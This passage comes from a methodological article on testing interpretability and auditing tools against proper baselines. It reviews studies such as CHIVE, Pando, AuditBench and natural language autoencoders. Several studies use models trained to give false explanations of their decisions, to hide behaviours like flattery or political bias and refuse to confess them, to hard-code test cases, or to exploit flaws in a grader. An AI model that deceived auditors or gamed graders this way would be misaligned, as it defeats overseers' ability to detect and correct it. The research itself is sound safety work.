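The score, AUROC, is the chance that the reader gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5. The researchers repeated the test with two other readers.

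| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any reader, and two tools made Gemini much worse. Changing the number of tool calls or tokens did not help Opus, and neither did an overnight search in which Claude Fable 5 optimised the prompts and settings. The result was the same with Qwen3 8B as the target. Without the baseline, a score of 0.81 with a tool would look like good evidence for the tool.

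The readers did use what the tools gave them. Opus changed its yes-or-no verdict on 8% to 16% of claims, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. In most of these cases, it switched to predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the natural language autoencoder, accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%.

One reason is that the tools describe what is present in the activations but rarely what causes what. Among 479 true claims, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only three. Vaguer clues were common, but combining them with the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by 0.001. Some clues were misleading. In one case, Gemma filled in the streaming channel "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so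 Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

In the post that announced the work, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons for not dismissing these tools. Most of the behaviours they tested were simple mistakes or odd choices, and more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations. When Anthropic uses the tools to study a new model, it often asks what the model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour. Investigators can also concentrate on unusually specific outputs, which may be more informative than the average. Finally, they say the tools provide evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain.

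These are reasons the tools might do better elsewhere, but they are not evidence that the tools do. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and recommend treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive. They add that most case studies in system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, do not compare the tools with reading the transcript. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much the tools contributed.

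The CHIVE paper also tested privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's, using the same data about each target. The models were no better at predicting themselves. This conflicts with the 2025 study's results for the same two models, and the researchers are not sure why. An advantage in self-prediction may be fragile, or models may need more training data to show it on such a varied task.

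They also trained models to explain their own behaviour in words, then gave the explanations to reader models that had to judge the claims. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong. A tester who used only a weak reader would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who used a strong reader.

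### The same examples for every method

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues compared tools with questioning on models whose true decision rules they knew. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, each to make yes-or-no decisions about cars, films or policy violations. Every case had ten fields, such as a car's price and colour, and each model's hidden rule depended on one to four of them. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields, and some to give no explanation.

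Each method received the same ten decisions from a model. In most conditions, GPT-5.1 read them, along with at most one extra source of information, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to new cases. The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly.

| Extra information | Model trained without explanations | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
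|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote among decision trees (no language model) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models' explanations were true, asking for an explanation was the best method. When the explanations were missing or false, only gradient-based tools helped, adding about 3 to 5 points. These tools measure how sensitive the answer is to each field, and relevance patching is a refined version of them. The logit lens (which translates intermediate activations into likely next tokens), sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing added almost nothing.

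Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason by analysing the scores several methods gave to the fields. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the logit lens it explained only 2%, while the identity of the field explained 47%. The logit lens mostly revealed which field the model was reading, which the reader could already see in the input.

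They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let *D* be the examples, *V* the model's own explanation, *X* a new case, *Y* the model's decision and *W* the tool's output. For the best possible reader, adding *W* raises accuracy by at most

√(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

where *I* is the information, in nats, that *W* provides about *Y* once the reader has everything else. If *W* provides 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points, and if it provides nothing, accuracy can't rise at all. As in conditional probing, only information that the reader lacks counts.

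Real readers are not ideal, however, and may benefit from a tool that merely saves them work. The last row of the table shows the results of a simple program that classified each new case by a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten examples. It had no access to the activations, but it did better than GPT-5.1 with the same examples and came within about three points of relevance patching. The program had an advantage because it was designed for rules that were decision trees. Even so, part of what the gradient methods added may have been information that GPT-5.1 could have worked out from the examples.

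In the main comparison, no reader received both the model's explanation and a tool's output. The table therefore doesn't show whether gradients add anything to a truthful explanation, which is what the formula describes.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Auditing a model without knowing what to look for is harder than predicting its yes-or-no decisions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been trained not to confess it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

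The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. It did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. In these tools, a separate model wrote many varied prompts for the target and returned all the responses. Success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%, depending on the prompting technique. When the agent had to use the same techniques without the separate model, it did no better than with chat alone.

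The five tools that read or change activations helped only on some models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four points. One of the tools, which steers the model towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3% because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

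How useful these tools appear depends on the baseline. On one of the models sceptical of AI regulation, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools. The sparse autoencoder looks like a clear success compared with chat, but not compared with those black-box tools. These comparisons do not match effort as closely as Pando does, because the black-box tools include a helper model and many extra samples from the target. They still show that chat alone is too weak a baseline for claiming that looking inside a model was necessary.

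A failed run doesn't always mean the tool's output was uninformative. One model cheats by writing code for specific test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features in it related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Readers may ignore a useful tool, be misled by its noise, or fail to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis.

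### Natural language autoencoders

One of the tools in the CHIVE test has a stronger claim to be reading activations than most, because its training requires its descriptions to preserve what is in them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together. One copy turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. The training rewards accurate reconstruction. Performance is the fraction of variance explained:

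1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (mean squared distance from the average activation)

A text would score 0 if it led only to the average activation and 1 if it led to a perfect copy. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim that the texts become more informative over training and can reveal things the model doesn't say. They tested the first claim with five tasks, such as inferring a user's traits from activations, and the scores rose, though sometimes only slightly. They acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do very well on all five, so the tasks are useful for comparing autoencoders but don't show that the autoencoders reveal anything a reader of the input would miss.

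The texts also contain many false statements, or confabulations. The researchers ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and had another model check each statement about a document against the original. Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about specific details. For example, when the document was about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a source that the document didn't mention. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The share of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

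This check works only for statements about the input, because nobody can look up what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used indirect evidence for one such hidden state, whether the model suspects it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted a transcript as showing awareness if the explanation for any of those tokens referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. Only two ordinary coding sessions (4%) showed awareness, and both were about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce awareness.

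Someone who read only the prompts might notice the same differences, since test questions are often easy to recognize. A further experiment is more convincing because it left the prompts unchanged. The researchers altered the model's activations along a direction associated with being tested, and the measured awareness rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it.

The natural language autoencoder's clearest advantage over other tools came in an audit of a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents about a fictional research paper. An agent with the natural language autoencoder could discover this motive without access to the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The natural language autoencoder also helped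 agents that could search all the training data. It gave no benefit when they could search only the pretraining data, because a simple search quickly found the invented documents. It also did not significantly increase the number of specific odd behaviours that agents found.

The autoencoder reading the activations started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents. This may not matter to an auditor, because the discovery was correct and useful. To support a claim about what the activations contain, the researchers would need to run the same autoencoder on activations from a version of the model that had never seen those documents. If it still mentioned flaws in the grader, the information would be coming from the autoencoder's weights.

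The CHIVE paper offers a baseline for another use of the autoencoder, which is to suggest causes of puzzling behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which the autoencoder had pointed to a cause, such as Claude replying in Russian because of faulty training data. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for their five best guesses at the cause. In 74 of 80 attempts, the cause was among the first three guesses. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. But the result suggests that in these cases the autoencoder mostly helped choose among hypotheses that a capable reader could have proposed without it.

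### Choosing cases where the reader and the large model differ

The reader's own knowledge interferes least with the test when it would lead to a different answer from the large model's. Millicent Li and colleagues suggest finding such cases by fine-tuning the large model on new facts, using events from after the reader's training data ends, or collecting questions the two models answer differently.

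Fine-tuning gives the tester the most control but may make the test too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that it changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, so a tool that finds an implanted fact may fail on knowledge from ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues note that when a model is trained to keep a word secret, a tool can succeed by looking for any concept that is active but absent from the prompt. Recent events and natural disagreements are more realistic, but they give the tester less control over what else differs between the models.

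The answers should consist of words the reader can already produce, combined in ways it could not predict. A reader that was never trained on an invented country's name may be unable to write it, even if the activations identify it perfectly. The shuffled biographies avoid this problem because the countries and foods are real and only their assignment to people is new. The tester should also include some questions that the reader can answer correctly and the large model cannot. If the reader gives its own answer and attributes it to the large model, its other reports are hard to trust.

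With natural disagreements, the tester checks whether the reader moves towards the large model's answer. Suppose the reader and the large model choose different answers to 200 questions with four options each. Some answers will change by chance, so the tester runs the reader again both with and without the explanation. Without it, the reader switches to the large model's answer on 12 questions. With it, the reader switches to the large model's answer on 60 questions and to one of the other two new options on 30. If the explanation had only made the reader change answers at random, those 90 changes would have been spread evenly over the three new options, and only about 30 would have matched the large model's answer.

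Some of the 200 questions should be ones that the large model gets wrong. A reader can get closer to a correct answer just by thinking again, but it is unlikely to make the large model's particular mistakes unless the explanation conveys them.

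## Replacing the explanation with empty or mismatched ones

A reader-only baseline removes the explanation, but any resulting change in score may not come from the explanation's content. Adding an explanation also makes the prompt longer and may lead the reader to think harder about the task. The tester can control for these effects by running the same test with a null explanation, one that should be useless. If the null explanation scores nearly as well as the real one, the real one's score is not evidence that it explains the model.

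The table lists five replacements, from the mildest to the most severe.

| What replaces the real explanation | What a good score would mean |
|---|---|
| The same explanation with one claim removed | The claim was unnecessary, or another claim repeats it |
| The same labels, shuffled among the parts | The score does not depend on which label goes with which part |
| A fluent text of equal length with no content | Any text that looked like an explanation would have helped as much |
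| An explanation of a randomly initialised model | The method picks up structure in the data or the architecture, not what the model learned |
| An explanation of the smaller model, made by the same method | The explanation covers only what the two models share |

### Removing one claim at a time

A good overall score may come from only some of an explanation's claims. To find out which ones, the tester deletes one claim at a time, repeats the test and records any drop in the score. If a ten-sentence guide raises a small model's score by 12 points, and deleting eight of the sentences doesn't lower that score, the gain comes from the other two.

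This procedure can miss claims that duplicate each other. If two sentences give the same advice, deleting either one changes nothing, but deleting both might remove the whole benefit. The tester should also delete claims in groups, or start from an empty explanation and add them one by one.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. They then compared the effects of deleting groups of each kind. Unstable features activate less than half as often as stable ones, so they deleted four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Deleting the unstable features raised the model's loss only modestly,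 while deleting the stable ones raised it much more.

The unstable features also had labels, often about word fragments. An explanation that listed every label would therefore include many for features that contribute little to the model's predictions.

### Shuffling the labels

A shuffled explanation keeps all the original labels but attaches them to the wrong parts. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, ran a version of this test on models that make predictions from tables of data, such as one that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. They studied four methods that estimate how each input affects a prediction: partial dependence plots, accumulated local effects, SHAP and LIME.

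Selbæk and Hammer first turned each explanation into a predictor. For every input, the explanation gives a curve showing how the prediction changes with that input's value. The predictor takes one effect from each curve and adds the effects to a constant. Its score is the share of the variance in the model's predictions that it reproduces on new data, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. For the null explanation, they shuffled the values along each curve, which kept the sizes of the effects but assigned them to the wrong input values. They also tried curves of random noise. The table gives average scores over 13 datasets and four types of model.

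| Method | Intact | Shuffled | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | −0.617 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | −0.741 | −0.693 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | −0.380 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | −0.196 |

Every shuffled explanation did worse than predicting the average, so the intact scores depend on the explanations' content. But the shuffled score is a poor baseline. SHAP beats its shuffled version by 1.2 and beats predicting the average by only 0.8, because wrong information lowers the score and an empty explanation would not. LIME's score fell the least because its estimated effects were small, so shuffling them did less damage. A tester should report the intact, shuffled and empty scores separately.

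Selbæk and Hammer also ran a control that used no explanation method. They averaged the model's own predictions at each value of an input and used those averages as the curves. With one fitted coefficient per input, the control scored 0.781, partial dependence scored 0.805, and SHAP scored 0.823. SHAP therefore closed about 19% of the gap between the control and a perfect score, a far smaller contribution than the shuffled comparison suggests.

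Null explanations can also expose a bad metric. Selbæk and Hammer tested six metrics on intact explanations and shuffled versions of them. Their own metric rated the intact one better 99.5% of the time. Three others did so less often than the 50% expected by chance: infidelity, an established measure of how well an explanation predicts the effect of small changes to the input (35%), and two metrics that reward explanations for concentrating on a few inputs (28% and 29%).

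Some tests give scores that don't depend on the explanation. SHAP's effects for any one case always add up to the model's prediction minus its average prediction. If a tester predicts a new case by averaging these totals over similar cases, only the totals affect the result, so invented effects with the same totals would get the same score. Shuffling the effects within each case would reveal the problem, because the score would not change.

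The tester should shuffle the labels many times, because one shuffle is only one random draw. If the labels carried no information, the real explanation would have a 1 in 100 chance of beating all of 99 shuffled ones. Swapping similar labels, such as "Python loops" and "Python functions", tests whether the labels are right in detail, whereas a reader will easily notice a swap between "Python code" and "French recipes".

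### Random circuits

For a circuit, the equivalent of a shuffled explanation is a random circuit of the same size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Claudia Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses this baseline to examine six circuits from the literature. Its tests include whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour better than random circuits do, and whether removing it does more damage than removing a random one. Circuits built into a model by hand behaved as they should, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

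A random circuit is usually easy to beat, because it is likely to omit something essential. If a task needs five particular attention heads out of 144, a random selection of 20 will almost never contain all five. A harder comparison keeps the heads that everyone agrees are important and randomises the rest. If the published circuit does no better than this, the additional parts it names explain no more than randomly chosen ones.

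### A fluent text with no content

When the explanation is a text, the tester can replace it with another of the same length, format and tone that contains no information about the large model. For a guide to solving programming problems, the replacement might advise the reader to study the question, plan the solution and check for mistakes. This advice could well help a small model a little. If the real guide doesn't help more, its account of the large model's methods has added nothing.

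An empty explanation can have a large effect. For example, randomly highlighted words helped people spot fake hotel reviews nearly as much as the real explanations did.

The tester can have a language model write the replacement, giving it the real explanation's length and format but not its content. This model shouldn't see the test questions either, or it might add useful hints. The tester could instead use a text about a different task, but that may mislead the reader in the same way as shuffled labels.

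### Explaining a random network

A randomly initialised network has learned nothing, so an explanation method that scores as well on it as on a trained network is not measuring what the trained network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders this way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each. In one, they replaced every weight with noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained input and output token vectors and randomised everything else. They also used Pythia's published weights from before training.

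For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features. It then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage had activated the feature. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

In a further control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so the same word never had the same vector twice. The scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the test does not always give high scores.

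Descriptions of features in random networks can be true. Random weights still turn the word "Tuesday" into roughly the same activations whenever it appears, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for "Tuesday", and that label will correctly predict when the feature is active. But the label only describes information in the input that the network has passed along. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random ones it stayed low, with many features responding to one or a few tokens. The trained models did have more abstract features, but the interpretability score didn't account for abstraction. Heap and colleagues therefore say that autoencoders may well find more in trained models than in random ones, even though the average score doesn't show it.

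### Random features for a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. The researchers fixed either the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, or the decoder, which holds the features' directions, at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions move but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

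On Gemma-2-2B, the mild version scored close to ordinary autoencoders: 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for finding a known concept in a single feature, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on a test that edits one fact about a subject while leaving others alone.

These results are less damning than they look, because the mild version is not very random. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A feature that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction, so it has plenty of room to learn. The stricter versions did clearly worse on some tests. The editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 when the decoder was completely fixed. The share of variance explained was 0.58 with a fixed decoder and 0.60 with a fixed encoder,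 compared with 0.85 for an ordinary autoencoder. Only about 30% of the fixed encoder's features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

The concept-finding test is the most worrying case, since even the completely fixed decoder matched the ordinary autoencoder on it in one setting, at 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The test is also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on a single autoencoder and calculated that two scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful, which is more than the difference between 0.69 and 0.72.

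Chanin found a worse problem with two other scores in SAEBench. They fell as the autoencoders trained, so anyone who relied on them would prefer the untrained version. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, reports the same failure for another measure, but also finds measures that clearly separate trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

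*SAE-Audit* (2026) uses a language model to predict clinical trial outcomes. It compares an autoencoder's features with a random dictionary of the same size and with the model's own neurons.

| Measure | Autoencoder | Random dictionary | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that pass a standard interpretability test | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Features that pass a harder version | 25% | 4% | 7% |
| Clinical attributes detected reliably | 58 | 19 | 5 |

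On the harder test, which separates the conditions best, the autoencoder had about six times as many passes as the random dictionary. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes another effective test, in which researchers used features to control how a model identifies indirect objects. A decoder fixed at random values performed markedly worse than a trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the metrics rather than of autoencoders, and the later results support that reading. Before citing a feature score, a tester should check that random features fail the same test.

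Another check is to repeat the training with a different seed and see whether the same features reappear. In the autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that in a transcoder with about 32,000 features, only 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those corresponded to individual neurons of the original model. This check works only if the runs start from different random values. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) criticises an earlier claim of stable features because the runs had shared their entire initial decoder, so they would have agreed to some extent even if they had learned nothing in training.

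### Control tasks and flexible mappings

Many tests place a trained component, such as a probe, between the explanation and the score. That component may learn to do the task itself, so it needs its own control. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed one called a control task. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. In the control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed, arbitrary label, such as 7 for "cat" and 3 for "run", then trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model can't have learned them, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word.

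Hewitt and Liang subtracted the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity. If a probe is right 97% of the time about parts of speech and 92% about arbitrary labels, its selectivity is 5 points, and the 97% is weak evidence about the language model. They found that linear probes tended to be more selective than small neural network probes with similar accuracy.

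The same problem affects claims that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To test such a claim, researchers look for a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then change one variable through the mapping and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They also trained flexible mappings for randomly initialised language models and got a 100% match with an algorithm for identifying indirect objects, a task those models could not do.

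A perfect match is therefore weak evidence unless the mapping is simple. How simple it must be depends on how one thinks networks store information, and there is no agreed answer. The tester can fit the same kind of mapping to a random network and to a deliberately wrong algorithm, and see how much better the real pair does.

### Fitted correction maps

A correction fitted after the explanation can also contribute to the explanation's score. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, the neurons that the researchers kept in Gemma 3 4B needed a trained linear map to beat transcoders at preserving the model's predictions. Without the map, the neurons reproduced the layer's output worse than a constant average would, so the winning score reflects both the neurons and the map.

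The researchers trained the map partly to match the model's predictions, and it beat the transcoders on that same measure. Transcoders usually learn only to reproduce a layer's output. A fairer comparison would fit the same map to the transcoder's output with the same training objective. A second control would fit the map to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. If the random neurons did nearly as well, the choice of neurons would not matter much.

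The researchers have a good argument that a linear map can only rescale and mix what the neurons supply. It can use correlations to fill in for some of the missing neurons, but it can't add information about the input that the remaining ones lack. This argument doesn't cover one version of their method, which also passes the layer's input through a trained connection that bypasses the neurons. That connection might approximate part of the layer without them, so this version needs a control with the connection and no neurons.

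Even a very small correction can affect an explanation's score. When Selbæk and Hammer fitted one coefficient per input to LIME's curves, LIME's score rose from 0.540 to 0.762, while SHAP's rose by only 0.025. LIME's curves contained most of the relevant information but on the wrong scale. Selbæk and Hammer left the coefficients out when they tested shuffled explanations, because fitting them could have partly repaired the damage from shuffling.

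### Explanations derived from the smaller model

The hardest null explanation to beat is the one produced by applying the same method to the smaller model. It is fluent and specific, and it may be true of both models. If it does as well as the large model's explanation, the test has detected nothing in the large model's explanation that is specific to the large model.

In the invented example, a guide to programming problems raised a small model's score from 30% to 42%, and the large model scored 60%. The tester has the same explainer read the small model's own solutions and write a second guide under the same instructions. If the second guide raises the small model's score from 30% to 40%, most of the original improvement came from having any competent guide. Measured from this 40% baseline, the original guide closes (42 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 10%, of the gap to the large model, down from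 40% of the gap when measured from 30%.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, swapped explanations in this way to save money. LIME explains a model's answer by deleting about 1,000 combinations of words from the input, recording the model's response to each, and fitting a simple formula that gives every word a weight. Running LIME on an expensive model such as GPT-4o can cost more than the explanation is worth, so Liu and colleagues ran it on cheap models and used the resulting formulas to predict GPT-4o's responses. The table shows how often these predictions were correct.

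| Task | Formula from Qwen 2.5 7B | Formula from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 89.6% | 91.7% |
| MMLU exam questions | 80.8% | 88.0% |
| Short factual answers | 89.4% | 97.7% |

The cheap model's explanations were 92% to 98% as accurate as GPT-4o's own. Across their experiments, Liu and colleagues report more than 90% of the accuracy for about a tenth of the cost. For sentiment, explanations from a model with 7 billion parameters scored only two points below GPT-4o's 91.7%, so that figure alone doesn't show that LIME captured something about GPT-4o. Some of the remaining accuracy may need no explanation at all. If deleting a few words usually leaves GPT-4o's answer unchanged, a formula that ignores every word and predicts no change will also score well.

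Before using a cheap model's explanations, Liu and colleagues tested the model on a sample of inputs where it gave the same answer as the expensive one, and required its explanations to be at least 90% as accurate as the expensive model's. They then used the cheap model to explain a new input only if both models gave the same answer. Requiring agreement is a sensible way to save money, but it excludes the inputs on which the larger model's additional knowledge would show.

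The effect is clear on MMLU's high school chemistry questions. Across all the questions, formulas from Qwen 2.5 7B predicted GPT-4o's responses 58.6% of the time, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o's own formulas. On only the questions where the two models agreed, Qwen's figure rose to 73.4%. The researchers suggest that chemistry problems often need exact calculation, so small differences in ability lead to different answers, whereas subjects such as history depend more on understanding text, which the models do similarly.

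They also used the explanations to shorten GPT-4o's prompts. They ranked the worked examples in each prompt by the importance an explanation gave them, then deleted the least important ones for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could delete 60.5% of the examples using GPT-4o's own explanations, 55.4% using the cheap models' explanations, and 45.9% by choosing at random. The cheap models' explanations therefore allowed about 92% as many deletions as GPT-4o's own, but only 65% of the improvement over random deletion, so about a third of that improvement was specific to GPT-4o.

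In another task, the researchers added misleading examples to sentiment-classification prompts, then used explanations to find and remove them. GPT-4o's accuracy was 87.1% after random deletions, 94.0% when a smaller model's explanations guided the deletions, and 94.2% when its own did. The smaller model's explanations therefore provided 97% of the gain over random deletion.

The swap is harder for explanations of a model's internal parts, because the two models have different parts. For features, the tester can train the same kind of autoencoder on the smaller model, pair features from the two models that activate on the same passages, and give each of the large model's features its partner's label. For circuits, the tester can take a description of the smaller model's circuit and check whether the large model depends on the same steps. Tigges and colleagues did this for the task of identifying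 indirect objects. They looked for the 160-million-parameter model's steps in larger models, and much of the description also fit those models.

If the large model's explanation beats the smaller model's, it contains something specific to the large model, but that may not be knowledge. It could be a bias or a characteristic mistake, which would help predict GPT-4o's answers without helping anyone answer chemistry questions. To check whether it is knowledge, the tester can give each explanation to the smaller model and compare that model's results on new questions of the kind that only the large model gets right.

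## Interpreting partial recovery

Suppose a tester gives a small model the same 200 questions under five conditions, and also gives them to a large model unaided. The scores in this table are invented. The last column shows *G*, the share of the gap between each baseline's score and the large model's score that the explanation closes.

| Condition | Score | *G* of the explanation from this baseline |
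|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 20% | 70% |
| With an empty text of the same length | 22% | 68% |
| With an explanation of the smaller model | 27% | 61% |
| With examples of the large model's outputs | 38% | 25% |
| With the explanation of the large model | 41% | |
| Large model alone | 50% | |

A tester who ran only the first baseline would report that the explanation closed 70% of the gap. Measured from the best matched baseline, it closed 25%, and that may be due to chance. The explanation beat the examples by three percentage points, or six questions. If each condition had used its own 200 questions, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −7 to 13 points. Distinguishing a true three-point difference from zero would then take about 2,040 questions per condition.

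Using the same questions for both helps, but not enough here. A six-question lead would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the explanation did better on six questions and the examples did better on none. With a seven-to-one split, a lead that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

If the tester treats the conditions as separate samples, the explanation of the large model beats the explanation of the smaller model by 14 points, with an interval of about 5 to 23. It falls short of the large model itself by nine points, with an interval of about −1 to 19, so the tester can't be sure that any of the gap remains. A test this size shows that the explanation contains something useful and specific to the large model, but not whether it did better than the examples.

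### What each comparison supports

| Baseline | Explanation scores below it | Explanation scores about the same | Explanation scores above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | The explanation misleads or distracts the model | There is no sign of added knowledge | Something about the prompt helps |
| Empty text | The content does harm | Any text of that kind would have helped as much | The content helps |
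| Explanation of the smaller model | The smaller model's own methods are more useful to it | The useful content is common to both models | Something specific to the large model helps |
| Examples of the large model's outputs | Showing the outputs works better than explaining them | There is no sign that explaining adds to showing | The explanation conveys something the examples do not |
| Large model alone | Part of the large model's lead is missing | The explanation closes the gap on this task | The explainer or the smaller model contributed something too |

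"About the same" means that the test found no clear difference between the two scores, though a small test may miss a real one. An explanation that scores below the examples may still add knowledge, since the examples may convey the same knowledge more effectively. In the invented results, the explanation scores above the first three baselines and about the same as the fourth, so the strongest claim the tester can make is the one in the third row.

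### How high the score has to be

Researchers disagree about how much a partial score is worth even when the baselines are sound. In the 2023 dialogue, Greenblatt argued for a recovery threshold of about 99% on web text, because he estimated that GPT-4 performs only as well as GPT-3.5 when recovery is below 98%. If the dangerous abilities are ones that GPT-3.5 lacks, an explanation that recovers 90% of GPT-4's performance may cover only abilities that pose no safety concern.

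Shlegeris wanted a similarly high standard, "many nines of reliability", whereas Nanda seemed content with more than 50%. He asked how Nanda chose 50% as the threshold for counting an explanation of one component as a sign of progress.

Nanda called Greenblatt's argument compelling but didn't accept the 99% threshold. He expected models to be mostly dull heuristics that interact in strange ways, which would make 99% almost impossible to reach. He said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if he believed that threshold was necessary. He thought the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and the smaller model lies in a few crucial places, not in GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere, and someone might understand those places without understanding the rest.

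He may be right about that, but it doesn't make a 90% average more informative. If the important differences are in a few places, an explanation that recovers 90% could miss them all, while one that recovers 60% could include them. His argument is a better reason to measure those places separately than to lower the threshold for the average.

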